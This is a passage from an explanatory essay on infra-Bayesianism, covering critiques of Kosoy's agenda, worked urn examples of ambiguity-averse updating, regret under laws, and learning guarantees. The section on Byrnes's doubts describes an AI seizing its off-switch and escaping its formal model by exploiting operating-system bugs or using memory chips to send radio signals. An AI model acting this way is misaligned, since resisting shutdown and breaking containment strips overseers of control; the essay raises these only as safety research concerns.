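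A defender can reply that Kosoy wants to design an AI with the right goals, so nobody would need to guess them. Matolcsi considers this reply, but he expects opaque training methods to produce a transformative AI first. He could imagine a successor to deep learning, but he would be astonished if it were easy to understand. Kosoy also hopes that a mathematical theory of deep learning will show how deep learning approximates the ideal. Matolcsi would welcome such a theory but doubts that it would show this. He thinks even a very successful theory of the human brain would describe something far from any ideal agent.

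By his account, Kosoy guesses that people will still gain useful insights into real systems by viewing them as approximations of infra-Bayesian agents. In her comments on Byrnes's essay, she made a more precise claim about ordinary Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over a prior. She argued that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes as γ approaches 1, for some natural prior. She believes that deep reinforcement learning satisfies such bounds too, but that theorists cannot yet describe the prior or the speed of convergence.

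If she is right, even a patchwork of heuristics approximates the ideal in a definite sense. But Matolcsi was asking how fast it converges. If regret can never exceed 1, a theorem that bounds it by 1,000/√T after T rounds adds no information about the first million rounds. The prior matters just as much. Under a prior on which actions make no difference, every policy has zero regret, so the claim depends heavily on which priors count as "natural". A policy can also have vanishing regret on every bandit and still do as badly as possible elsewhere, as the agent that kept playing Y showed. Until theorists can state the prior and the speed, we can predict little about a system's behaviour from the claim that it approximates the ideal.

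### When the ideal is a different kind of thing

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raises a more basic doubt in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), which he wrote shortly before the first infra-Bayesian posts appeared. He disputes the view that reasoning works only to the extent that it approximates the Bayesian ideal, arguing that an idealised version of a process may be a different kind of process.

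Ngo's main example is Blockhead, an imaginary machine described by the philosopher Ned Block that consists only of a gigantic lookup table. In Ngo's version, the table lists the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. Blockhead would act like a perfect superintelligence for a million years, but studying it would teach us almost nothing about how an AI thinks. Ngo makes the same complaint about Solomonoff induction, which has to simulate the universe that each of its programs describes in order to update on evidence. A mind that reasons well is not doing a scaled-down version of this. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is the table of optimal actions for every situation, which is too large to learn in any interesting environment. Ngo calls this table "particularly effective as a red herring because we can do proofs about it".

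He also argues, through a dialogue between an agnostic and a Bayesian, that a limited reasoner may do worse by imitating the ideal. An ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis, but a person who tried to do so would waste time on far-fetched ideas. The ideal Bayesian also gains nothing by making predictions before the evidence arrives, while a person who skipped this step would lose a good protection against explaining everything after the fact.

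A commenter defended the ideal by comparing it to the Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine of maximum efficiency. Writing the equations of thermodynamics on a car engine won't improve it, but a good engine designer still knows them. Carnot's limit on the share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − T_cold/T_hot,

with temperatures in kelvin. With a source at 600 and surroundings at 300, no engine can exceed 50%, whatever its design. A theory of ideal agents could be useful in the same way, without describing how any real system works inside. But Carnot's limit doesn't tell a designer whether a particular engine will explode, and alignment researchers mostly need knowledge of that sort.

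Infra-Bayesianism avoids part of Ngo's criticism because its hypotheses don't have to simulate a universe. A hypothesis can be a law such as "every second bit is zero", which takes almost no computation to check. Matolcsi suspects that this advantage won't last, and that any laws detailed enough to serve an agent well would also be impossibly complex.

Ngo said in the comments that he had partly been aiming at AI safety researchers who use mathematical models of near-ideal reasoning, but that he didn't have time for a thorough critique. He later offered two objections inspired by the philosophy of science in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, and promised a follow-up on how to formalise an alternative. He therefore objects to a particular ideal, and seems happy to look for a better one in mathematics.

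### The right problem with a different tool

Byrnes agrees with Kosoy that realizability is impossible in a complex world, and that hypotheses should be free to say nothing about most things. Scientific laws work like this: nobody rejects the conservation of energy because it fails to give the half-life of tritium. But Byrnes leans towards models that resemble prediction markets, in which each trader bets only on the subjects they know and the prices combine what everyone knows. He thinks the human cortex builds its picture of the world in a similar way, which would mean the method can support general intelligence. He worries that infra-Bayesianism might take too much computation.

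Kosoy replied that the market models describe an agent that only makes forecasts, and that it is unclear how to apply them to an agent that acts. She also saw no reason to think that infra-Bayesianism needs more computation than the market models do.

Byrnes has a larger doubt about what a regret bound can prove about safety. In Kosoy's approach, researchers first state precisely what a safe AI would do, then look for an algorithm that provably comes close to doing it. For example, one worry is that an AI will seize control of its off-switch. If this would score badly on the AI's objective, an algorithm with low enough regret won't do it, and the proof doesn't need to mention off-switches. Byrnes could find no particular flaw in this argument, but it struck him as too easy. Whenever he thought about an actual algorithm that might reach general intelligence, the off-switch problem looked very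 hard.

Kosoy compared her approach to cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure covers every attack the model allows, without having to list them. Such proofs take a lot of work and still rest on unproven assumptions. The comparison is fair, but attackers often succeed by doing something outside the model. Byrnes describes how an AI program might do the same, by exploiting a bug in its operating system or manipulating its memory chips to send radio signals. The regret bound covers only the program's intended output. Kosoy has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which keeps a computation encrypted while it runs, but this is extremely inefficient.

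Byrnes believes the missing difficulty lies in how an AI would come to understand the world. To invent concepts that no human has thought of, it would have to try out lines of thought and learn which are productive, a process he calls "RL-on-thoughts" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). Such an AI would need to set itself sub-goals and plan ahead, and it might then work out that controlling its off-switch would help it go on learning. The danger would arise while the AI was still building its picture of the world, before anyone used that picture to choose actions. If an algorithm needs some special feature to prevent this, no regret bound can hold for versions without the feature, and any proof for the safe version will have to include a long discussion of it. Byrnes would like such theorems, but he expects that researchers will have to solve the alignment problem first.

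Kosoy agreed with Byrnes about the thinking process and said she was already trying to formalise it. She denied having a particular class of algorithms in mind, since her theory specifies what an algorithm should achieve, not how it works. In her framework, malign hypotheses in the prior represent the risk that an AI develops aims of its own. She said she uses failures like the off-switch problem to check whether she has accidentally assumed a difficulty away. Her replies show that the framework can represent the problem, but not that it could be solved by a proof without the long discussion Byrnes predicts. Byrnes described his confidence as low and thought she should continue her work.

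The pseudonymous writer tailcalled is less conciliatory. *Infra-Bayesianism* lists tailcalled's one-minute post "Against Infrabayesianism", from July 2025, which has a score of −15 from the forum's readers. Tailcalled had earlier argued with Kosoy directly in the prediction-market thread *Will I significantly deconvert Eliezer Yudkowsky from Bayesianism*, calling her theory "even more uncomputable and Gnostic than Bayesianism".

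Gnosticism, as tailcalled explains it, is the belief that a malevolent god created the world and that inner knowledge offers a way to escape. In the analogy, Murphy is the god and worst-case reasoning is the knowledge. tailcalled objects that infra-Bayesianism treats the world's hostility as a necessity rather than as something an agent might learn. Kosoy answered that the theory has nothing to do with malevolent deities. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn laws that restrict Murphy, and so discover that the world is less dangerous than it might have been. But it always assumes the worst about whatever those laws leave open. If the world is indifferent or friendly, the agent loses out by being this cautious, as did the agent that turned down a good bet on a coin.

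The charge about computation is that worst cases are harder to estimate by sampling than averages. An agent can often get a fair approximation of a Bayesian average by drawing a thousand possibilities at random and averaging the results. But if one possibility in a million is disastrous, a thousand random draws will miss it 99.9% of the time. tailcalled therefore expects a general-purpose infra-Bayesian prior to be harder to compute with than a Bayesian one, but admits to not fully understanding how infra-Bayesian updating affects the comparison.

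Kosoy replied that computability depends on the prior, and that partial hypotheses allow a prior to be both tractable and compatible with reality. Sometimes the structure of a problem also makes the worst case easy to find. If a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, the worst expected result of any bet on it is at one end of the range, so the agent only has to check two values. Kosoy's larger example was worlds with a small number of states, where learning is tractable for infra-Bayesian agents much as it is for ordinary ones. She said it is still very much an open problem whether there are tractable priors rich enough for a general agent. The sampling argument shows that one common shortcut fails, but it does not rule out others.

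### Bets on how people will build AI

Some of these disputes are mathematical, such as whether rich, tractable priors exist, but much of the rest depends on forecasts. Matolcsi predicts that opaque training methods will produce dangerous systems, far from any ideal, before anyone has an alternative. Byrnes predicts that capable systems will have to direct their own thinking. Kosoy needs either a new kind of AI, built on principles that people understand, or a theory of deep learning that connects existing systems to her ideal agents.

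Many people outside this debate share Matolcsi's assumption about methods. For example, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that he expected AI to reach human-level technical capabilities within two to four years, and he assumed these systems would be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current models.

So far this assumption has held. In October 2026 the leading systems are still large neural networks whose inner workings their developers only partly understand, and no leading developer has built one on infra-Bayesian principles. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length before they answer. This is much closer to Byrnes's RL-on-thoughts than to an agent that updates probabilities on a list of hypotheses. His claim that no regret bound for such a system could avoid the details of alignment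 remains untested, because nobody has a useful regret bound for such systems.

The same trend makes Kosoy's approach more relevant than it was when the best-known models mainly predicted text. Reinforcement learning pushes a system towards whatever scores well, and Kosoy's theory is about what high scores imply. A system might be a patchwork overall and still come close to optimal on the tasks it trains on most, as AlphaZero did in chess. But treating real systems as approximations of ideal agents, as Kosoy does, will help the people who train them only if theorists can work out the priors and rates of convergence before those systems become dangerous.

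## How infra-Bayesianism represents and updates beliefs

When a problem has finitely many outcomes, the central idea of infra-Bayesianism needs little more than averages and minimums, although critics complain that the mathematics is difficult. A credal set alone can represent what an agent knows and doesn't know, but updating it in the obvious way when the agent learns something can make the agent abandon a good plan. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by attaching two numbers to each distribution in the set.

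### An urn and a change of plan

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If y is the probability of drawing a yellow ball, red has a probability of 1/3 and black has a probability of 2/3 − y, where y can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The agent's credal set C contains one distribution for each value of y. The agent values a bet by its lower expectation, the smallest expected reward over the set:

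V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[f],

where f gives the reward for each colour. A bet that pays 1 on red is worth 1/3. A bet on black is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. A bet that pays on both black and yellow is worth 2/3, because those colours make up 60 of the 90 balls whatever y is.

Now someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets a reward of 1 and the game ends. If not, the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow, and must bet on red or black, with a reward of 1 if it is right. An agent that plans to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, so it has a 2/3 chance of winning. An agent that plans to bet on red wins with probability 1/3 + y, which could be as low as 1/3. The agent chooses the plan with the better worst case, so it plans to bet on black.

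Suppose the ball isn't yellow. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* lists this among the two most widely supported rules, under the name "full Bayesian updating", and traces it to several papers from the early 1990s. The probability of red becomes

(1/3) / (1 − y),

which ranges from 1/3 if there are no yellow balls to 1 if there are 60. The probability of black ranges from 2/3 down to 0. A bet on red now guarantees 1/3 and a bet on black guarantees nothing, so the agent switches to red.

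The agent had already allowed for this observation when it made its plan, so it has no good reason to switch. Economists call this failure dynamic inconsistency. An agent that foresaw the switch would give up almost 1/3 in advance to have someone hold it to black, since sticking to black guarantees 2/3 and switching guarantees only 1/3.

The other widely supported rule, named after Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, amounts in this example to keeping only the distribution that made the observation most likely. That distribution has no yellow balls and gives black a probability of 2/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. If the yellow ball paid nothing, a plan to bet on black would guarantee 0 and a plan to bet on red would guarantee 1/3. The agent should then plan to bet on red, but under the Dempster–Shafer rule it would still bet on black.

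In both games the agent learns the same fact about the same urn and chooses between the same bets, but its best plan is to bet on black in one game and red in the other. So no update rule that ignores the prize for yellow can match the best plan in both games.

### Two extra numbers

Full Bayesian updating discards information about how well each distribution predicted the observation. The agent was certain to learn "not yellow" if the urn has no yellow balls, but had only a 1/3 chance of learning it if the urn has 60. Both distributions still count equally after the update.

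One could keep this information by not scaling the probabilities back up to 1, but the agent would still abandon the plan. Red would keep its 1/3 and black its 2/3 − y, for a total of 1 − y. In the worst case, a bet on black would still be worth 0 and a bet on red 1/3.

The worst case for black is the urn with 60 yellow balls. But in that urn, the agent had a 2/3 chance of winning the yellow prize before it had to bet. The agent accounted for this chance when it made its plan, but its updated beliefs omit it. The agent therefore needs to remember what it would have won if the observation had been different.

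In infra-Bayesianism, each distribution μ comes with a scale λ and an offset b, neither of them negative. Aryal and colleagues, who use the finite version of the theory, write this as a pair (λμ, b), called an a-measure. For a reward function f, the pair has the value

λE_μ[f] + b.

An infradistribution is a set of such pairs, and its value V(f) is the smallest value any pair in the set gives for f. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

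To update on an observation, let I be 1 for outcomes that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and let g be the reward the agent would have received in the outcomes now excluded. Each pair changes as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμI, b + λE_μ[(1 − I)g]).

The update first keeps only the probability of outcomes that are still possible, without scaling it up. It then adds the expected reward from the excluded outcomes to the offset.

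In the original game, the agent starts with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0 for every y. After learning "not yellow", it keeps 1/3 for red and 2/3 − y for black, and the offset becomes y, because yellow had probability y and paid 1. The two bets are now worth

black: (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3

red: 1/3 + y, which is at least 1/3.

These are the values the agent calculated in advance, so it bets on black. If yellow pays nothing, the offset stays at 0. In the worst case, black is then worth 0 and red is worth 1/3, again matching the agent's advance calculations.

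The agreement holds for every infradistribution and every observation. If f is the reward function for a choice the agent makes after the observation, its value under an updated pair is

λE_μ[If + (1 − I)g] + b.

This is the value the original pair gives to the whole plan, which earns f if the agent makes the observation and g otherwise. Taking the minimum over all pairs therefore ranks choices the same way before and after the update.

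### Normalisation and Bayes' rule

A Bayesian scales probabilities so that they add up to 1. The equivalent conditions for an infradistribution are

V(0) = 0 and V(1) = 1,

where 0 and 1 stand for rewards that are the same in every outcome. The updated urn meets both conditions already. A constant reward of 0 leaves only the offset y, whose minimum is 0, and a constant reward of 1 gives (1 − y) + y = 1.

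If an update breaks these conditions, the agent subtracts V(0) from every offset and then divides all scales and offsets by V(1) − V(0), using the values from before the subtraction. This changes the value of every choice in the same way, so their ranking stays the same. In the game where yellow pays nothing, V(1) is 1/3, because only a third of the probability remains if there are 60 yellow balls. Dividing by 1/3 raises the value of betting on red from 1/3 to 1. A value of 1 means that betting on red secures the most the agent could be sure of getting from any reward after this observation, not that the agent has become certain the ball is red.

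Normalisation fails when V(0) equals V(1). In that case the worst outcome is equally bad whatever the agent does. This failure corresponds to a Bayesian trying to update on an event with probability zero.

When the set contains only one distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent knows that the urn has 30 red, 40 black and 20 yellow balls, and yellow pays 1. After the agent learns "not yellow", red still has weight 3/9 and black 4/9, and the offset is 2/9. Subtracting the offset and dividing by the remaining 7/9 gives red 3/7 and black 4/7, as Bayes' rule does. Removing the offset doesn't affect the agent's decision, because with only one distribution it adds the same amount to every choice. A Bayesian can therefore ignore what would have happened if the ball had been yellow. With several distributions, the offsets can differ, and the worst case may depend on them.

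An update can take the agent outside the class of credal sets. Suppose yellow pays 1/2. Only the two extreme urns matter, since every other case lies between them. After the update and normalisation, the urn without yellow balls assigns 1/2 to red and 1 to black, with no offset. The urn with 60 yellow balls assigns 1/2 to red and 0 to black, with an offset of 1/2. Their measures total 3/2 and 1/2, so neither element is an ordinary probability distribution. Under this infradistribution, a bet on red and a bet on black are each worth 1/2.

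### The price of keeping to a plan

The agent bets on black if yellow pays more than 1/2, bets on red if it pays less, and is indifferent between them if it pays exactly 1/2. By the time the agent bets, it can no longer win the yellow prize. Yet two agents offered the same bets, with the same information about the urn, could choose differently because their yellow prizes differed.

This violates consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity*, which reports an economic experiment, explains that people who are not neutral towards unknown probabilities have to relax either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. The experimenters rejected the hypothesis of Bayesian updating for more than half of their subjects. This result shows that the conflict matters for describing people, but it doesn't show which principle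 an ideal agent should give up.

Kosoy bases her case for keeping dynamic consistency on learning theory. A regret bound evaluates a policy from the agent's starting point, so an algorithm designed to meet it should keep pursuing its initial aims. She accepts that an earlier self may sometimes have reason to trust a later self's judgement over its own, for example if the later self has had more time to compute. But an agent that has only learned which of several foreseen events occurred has less reason to overrule its plan.

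An agent can also keep to its plans without offsets. Hanany and Klibanoff, in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, characterise rules that apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions in the set. Which ones the agent keeps depends on its preferences, the observation and the available choices. In the game where yellow pays 1, for example, such a rule could discard every urn with more than 30 yellow balls. After "not yellow", black would guarantee 1/2 and red 1/3, so the agent would still bet on black.

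Hanany and Klibanoff also show that such rules can accommodate typical behaviour in Ellsberg's paradox. People offered bets on an urn like this one often prefer red to black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single distribution can justify both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite. A worst-case agent has both preferences, and under these rules it can keep them without reversing its plans. The infra-Bayesian update is therefore not the only dynamically consistent one. It is attractive because its formula is simple and treats every element of the set in the same way.

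### Laws and Murphy

In the urn example, the agent made one decision, but an agent in reinforcement learning acts many times, and its observations depend on its actions. A hypothesis therefore has to cover every policy the agent might follow. In the simplest version of the theory, a law Λ takes a policy π and returns a credal set Λ(π) of probability distributions over complete histories. Murphy then picks the distribution in Λ(π) that is worst for the agent.

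One way to build a law is to take a set of environments and collect, for each policy, the distributions it could produce in them. Different sets of environments can give the same law, so the law doesn't determine which set was used. For example, consider an agent that acts once, choosing 0 or 1, and then makes an observation. In one environment it always observes 0, and in another it always observes 1. Adding a third environment, in which the observation copies the action, makes no difference, because the third environment matches the first if the agent plays 0 and the second if it plays 1.

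A law must also specify when Murphy chooses. Consider two laws about a coin whose flips the agent tries to predict, both of which allow every sequence of heads and tails. Under the first, Murphy chooses the coin's bias at the start and cannot change it later, so if the coin favours heads, the agent can find this out and predict heads. Under the second, Murphy chooses the result of each flip after the agent has made its prediction, so the agent can learn nothing about the next flip from past ones, and no policy can guarantee a single correct prediction.

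The infra-Bayesian version of regret compares the worst case for the agent's policy with the worst case for the best policy under the same law:

Regret(π, Λ) = max over P in Λ(π) of E_P[L] − min over π* of (max over P in Λ(π*) of E_P[L]).

L is the total loss, as before. If a law contains only one environment, Murphy has no choice to make, and this becomes ordinary regret.

Suppose that, under a certain law, the right lever of a slot machine pays a dollar 40% of the time and the left lever pays a dollar between 30% and 60% of the time. The agent's loss is 1 in each round it wins nothing and 0 otherwise. Always pulling the right lever has an expected loss of 0.6 a round, while always pulling the left has a worst-case expected loss of 0.7. No policy can guarantee an expected loss below 0.6, so the first policy has no regret and the second has a regret of 0.1.

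Now suppose the left lever actually pays 55% of the time. The agent that always pulls the right lever loses out on an average of 15 cents a round, but it still has no regret under this law, because regret compares guarantees, not actual results. Adding a sharper law to the hypothesis class, under which the left lever pays between 50% and 60% of the time, sets a stricter standard. Always pulling the right lever has a regret of 0.1 under that law, so an agent with low regret under both laws has to test the left lever and switch to it if it pays well. The agent therefore benefits from knowing many laws, including some much more precise than others.

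Defining laws in terms of whole policies also lets them describe predictors like Omega, although representing these predictors as ordinary environments requires an additional device, the Nirvana trick.

An agent with partial knowledge could judge a law by its worst case, its best case, or some compromise between the two. Kosoy argues for the worst case because it gives a guarantee. If the true environment satisfies a law and the agent has learned to do well under that law, it will get at least the reward that the law makes possible in the worst case. Using the best case gives no such guarantee. She has also argued that other sensible rules, such as minimising the largest regret, reduce to the worst-case rule if hypotheses can depend on the agent's utility function.

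### Does the agent fear every conceivable disaster?

Worst-case reasoning seems likely to make an agent too cautious to act. It would be absurd, for example, to plan a whole day around the possibility of having a stroke in the next minute. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, an outside reader's introduction to the theory, describes someone searching for a lost smartphone. They follow a blinking light but never quite rule out that the phone is at the other end of the room, and they start again at the slightest sign that something is wrong. Such caution may suit dangerous situations, but noise could badly disrupt the search.

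The worry has most force against an agent that puts every possibility into one set. An infra-Bayesian agent usually has many laws and a prior that gives each a weight. It finds the worst case under each law separately, then takes the weighted average:

value of π = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + …,

where Vᵢ(π) is the worst-case reward of π under law i. In terms of pairs, as Aryal and colleagues explain, Murphy must choose one element from each hypothesis and mix them in the proportions fixed by the prior. If the hypotheses were instead combined into a single set, Murphy could choose the worst element of all and ignore the rest.

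Suppose an agent is about to play a slot machine and a meteor might hit the building. The agent gives a weight of 0.95 to a law under which the game runs normally, with an average reward of 0.8 from the good lever and 0.2 from the bad one. It gives the remaining 0.05 to a law under which anything could happen, so either lever is worth 0 in the worst case. The good lever is then worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and the bad one 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. The second law adds the same amount to both values, so it doesn't affect the decision. If the agent had instead put both laws into one set, both levers would be worth 0 in the worst case, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the good one.

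Some actions might still be worthwhile with a meteor on its way. Suppose saying goodbye to its family for the evening is worth 0.1 to the agent whether or not the meteor arrives. An agent that pooled the laws would do this, since 0.1 is better than 0. The agent with a prior would keep playing, since 0.76 is better than 0.1, but it might make a quick phone call first. If the call reduces the expected reward from the game to 0.799 and guarantees 0.05 under the meteor law, the total is 0.95 × 0.799 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.762, which is slightly better than 0.76. The agent takes a precaution when the gain under the meteor law outweighs the loss in the game, after weighting each by the prior.

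Another objection is that the agent might destroy useful resources to keep them from Murphy. Murphy is only a name for taking a minimum, and the agent doesn't believe that an adversary is present unless some law makes that possible. Even then, the law's prior weight limits its influence. With rewards between 0 and 1, a law with a weight of 0.001 can change the difference in value between two policies by at most 0.001. For example, suppose that under one law a hidden enemy could use any available energy to cause harm, and under the only other law there is no enemy. Burning the energy would limit the damage and guarantee a reward of 0.3. Acting normally earns 1 if there is no enemy and 0 in the worst case if there is. The agent acts normally as long as it gives more than 0.3 of its prior weight to the law without an enemy.

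A prior can also stop the agent from being too timid about patterns it isn't sure of. Imagine 1,000 bits produced by a process it doesn't understand, although it suspects that 1s are more common than 0s. It can bet a dollar on 1 at even odds before each bit. Under a law that places no limits on the process, Murphy can make every bet lose. Under a second law, each bit is 1 with a probability of at least 60%, whatever came before. The agent could bet each time but stop if it ever falls $10 behind. This policy loses at most $10 under the first law. Under the second it has less than a 2% chance of stopping early, and its expected gain is at least $196. Even if the second law has a weight of only 0.1, the policy is worth at least

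0.1 × $196 − 0.9 × $10 = $10.60.

So the agent bets, and finds out whether its suspicion was right.

Kosoy gives a similar answer about strokes. One of the agent's laws can cap the probability of a stroke in the next few seconds, and an agent that learns this law can plan accordingly. In her view, an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what is both unknown and unknowable.

"Unknowable" here means unknowable to an agent with this set of laws. If the agent had no law under which 1s were more common, it would never bet on them, however often they appeared, whereas a Bayesian with a suitable prior over the coin's bias would soon start winning. The prior over laws therefore refutes the claim that infra-Bayesian agents must expect the worst about everything, but they can still be too cautious about whatever their laws don't specify.

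### Where the prior weights come from

The agent has a prior over laws even though it cannot assign probabilities to possible worlds. Kosoy justifies this by arguing that although the hypothesis class doesn't contain the exact truth, it probably contains a simplified version of it. One can imagine starting with a prior over complete descriptions of the world, most of them too complex to use, and replacing each with a simpler law that is true whenever the description is. Each description's weight passes to the law that replaces it.

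Kosoy suggests interpreting these weights as how important it is for the agent to have low regret under each law. Complex laws get less weight because they are harder to learn. The weights aren't quite the probabilities that each law is true, because several laws can hold at once. For example, if every second bit is zero, then every fourth bit is zero too. Kosoy also allows the agent to have Knightian uncertainty about the laws themselves, so that it uses a set of priors instead of one.

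When the agent makes an observation, it multiplies the weight of each law by

V(1 if observed, g otherwise) − V(0 if observed, g otherwise),

and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For a single probability distribution, this factor is the probability of the observation, so the weights change exactly as in Bayes' rule. In general, it measures how much is still at stake under the law after the observation. If nothing the agent does could affect the worst case any more, the factor is 0 and the law drops out.

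Unlike in Bayesian updating, which hypothesis an observation favours can depend on the payoffs for outcomes it rules out. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses about the urn, one with an unknown mix of black and yellow balls and the other with exactly 30 of each. If yellow pays nothing, observing "not yellow" multiplies the first weight by 1/3 and the second by 2/3, so the new weights are 1/3 and 2/3. If yellow pays 1, the factors are 1 and 2/3, so the new weights are 3/5 and 2/5.

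An infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs after an observation depend partly on its utility function, so researchers cannot read them only as beliefs about the facts, as they could with a Bayesian agent. A credal set is a clear claim about the world, since the true distribution is either in the set or not. This test no longer applies once the elements have different scales and offsets. Kosoy suggests thinking of a general infradistribution as a property that a distribution can satisfy to varying degrees, with a guarantee that varies accordingly.

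### How much of the mathematics is essential

The urn example requires only addition, multiplication, division and taking the minimum. The finite version that Aryal and colleagues use also requires only these operations. They don't need to list every distribution in a set, because the update maps straight lines to straight lines and never creates new corners. For the urn, tracking the cases with 0 and 60 yellow balls is enough.

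Appel and Kosoy's 2020 posts are much harder to read because they develop the theory for very general spaces of outcomes and look for a unique way to represent each belief. Some of this is hard to avoid. An agent that plays forever has infinitely many possible histories, and to prove that a worst case exists and that small changes to a policy have small effects, one must define when two distributions are close. Suppose two environments behave identically for a billion steps and differ afterwards. Total variation distance, a common measure, may count them as completely different. Appel and Kosoy use the weak topology, under which the two environments are close. This suits an agent that discounts the future.

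Even the simpler presentation needs limit arguments about infinite histories. *Proof section to an introduction to credal sets* groups these histories by what happens up to some time T, which gives finitely many groups. Two histories in the same group are at most γᵀ apart, and this bound shrinks to zero as T grows. The proof uses this to show that policies which agree for long enough produce almost the same distributions. A theory restricted to a fixed number of steps could avoid such arguments, but it would not cover the infinite games in which the literature usually defines learnability.

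Signed measures, which allow negative amounts of probability, are easier to leave out. Their purpose is to identify sets that look different but represent the same belief. In the game where yellow pays 1, the updated urn with no yellow balls gives red 1/3 and black 2/3, with no offset. The updated urn with 60 yellow balls gives red 1/3 and black 0, with an offset of 2/3. To get from the first to the second, one adds −2/3 to black and 2/3 to the offset. For any reward function f with values between 0 and 1, this changes the value by

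(2/3)(1 − f(black)),

which is never negative. The second element therefore never makes the worst case any worse, and the agent can ignore it. The same goes for every other mix of black and yellow. The updated set is equivalent to a single distribution with red 1/3 and black 2/3.

Appel and Kosoy represent each belief by the largest possible set, adding every element that leaves the worst case unchanged. Describing these additions requires negative amounts of probability, such as the −2/3 for black. A reader who only wants to calculate can instead remove redundant elements, which avoids negative amounts. Appel recalled that he and Kosoy had changed their minds roughly three times about which elements to add.

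The duality theorem lets one represent an infradistribution by the function V, which gives the value of each reward function, instead of by a set of pairs. V must satisfy the two normalisation conditions and some continuity requirements, and it must never fall when rewards rise. It must also be concave, which means that a mixture of two bets is worth at least the average of their separate values. In the original urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0, but half a bet on each is worth 1/3, because the black and yellow balls always total 60. For an ordinary probability distribution, the mixture is worth exactly the average. Appel and Kosoy proved that the functions meeting these conditions correspond one-to-one with infradistributions.

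Nobody needs this theorem to understand the urn, but it makes some of the theory shorter. In terms of V, the whole update with normalisation is

V_new(f) = [V(f if observed, g otherwise) − V(0 if observed, g otherwise)] / [V(1 if observed, g otherwise) − V(0 if observed, g otherwise)].

This formula has no scales or offsets, and its denominator changes the prior weights. Appel and Kosoy also used the functional form to reduce some long proofs about sets to a few lines. They acknowledged that their first three theorems, about representing beliefs as sets, were fairly elementary and had probably appeared elsewhere in a more general form.

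The remaining generality has more specialised uses. For example, the 2020 posts let I take values between 0 and 1 to handle observations that are more likely under some outcomes than others, such as a noisy sensor reading. They also define counterparts of many standard operations on probabilities, which help with building larger models but not with understanding what an infradistribution is.

Later writers have simplified the notation and the mathematics. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses only credal sets, which the 2020 posts call "crisp infradistributions", and replaces "belief functions" with laws. It also uses losses instead of rewards.

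Gelb's sequence can define regret and learnability without scales or offsets because the agent chooses a complete policy at the start. The policy already covers everything the agent might observe, so the agent never has to update. But choosing a complete policy takes a lot of work in practice. With two actions and two possible observations, a policy for just ten steps has to specify 1,023 choices, so there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible policies. The update rule lets an agent postpone most of these choices until it knows which situation it is in. It saves less work than Bayes' rule, though, because the agent still needs to know what it would have earned in the situations that didn't arise, which depends on what it would have done in them.

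Kosoy has questioned whether the update rule was necessary for the theory's guarantees, and has said that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice. She has also said it isn't clear how general infradistributions need to be. Her work on learning algorithms pointed towards a class even narrower than credal sets, while infra-Bayesian physicalism seemed to work better with a different class that uses the extra structure.

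## What has been proved about learning, and what has not

Kosoy and Appel have proved several guarantees for agents that can only partly describe their world. The value of each guarantee depends on how much of the world the agent's true laws cover.

### Learning against Murphy

In the simplest laws, called infra-bandits, each action has a credal set of distributions over observations, and these sets stay the same in every round. For example, action X might lead to observation 1 with a probability between 17% and 31%, and observations 2 and 3 might be equally likely after action Y. In each round, the agent acts and Murphy then picks a distribution from the set for that action.

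Every class of infra-bandits is learnable, and Matolcsi gives a short proof. The agent usually plays the action with the lowest average loss so far, but it keeps trying the others, less and less often. Suppose the true law guarantees an expected loss of at most c for some action. Because the agent keeps trying that action, the action's average loss settles at c or below, whatever Murphy does. The agent prefers another action only while that action's average is even lower, so the agent's overall average loss can exceed c only by an amount that shrinks to zero.

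Murphy knows the agent's policy and can mislead the agent by treating it well at first. Suppose the right lever of a slot machine costs 0.6 a pull on average, and the law lets Murphy choose the cost of each pull of the left one. He makes the first 1,000 pulls of the left lever free and charges 1 for each pull after that. The agent keeps pulling the left lever until its average cost there reaches 0.6, after 2,500 pulls. By then it has lost 1,500, which is what it would have expected to lose on 2,500 pulls of the right lever, because the free pulls offset the higher charges that followed.

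The agent in this proof never uses its laws. Kosoy notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) that when there are few actions, one can use existing algorithms for adversarial bandits, in which the rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round. The theorem shows that the infra-Bayesian definition of learning makes sense, but this case didn't need a new theory.

Kosoy also proved a result for worlds with hidden states. An ordinary model of such a world is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the state directly. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state produces an observation. In an infra-POMDP, the state and action determine only a credal set for the next state, and Murphy chooses from it. For example, a cleaning robot might know how its wheels behave but not where people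 will leave the chairs.

Kosoy's theorem covers infra-POMDPs that have finitely many states and are "communicating", meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 whatever Murphy does. The robot's law meets this condition if no arrangement of chairs can keep the robot out of a room for ever. The theorem would not apply if somebody could lock the robot in a cupboard permanently. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* generalises the model to supra-POMDPs, mainly to represent Newcomb-like problems.

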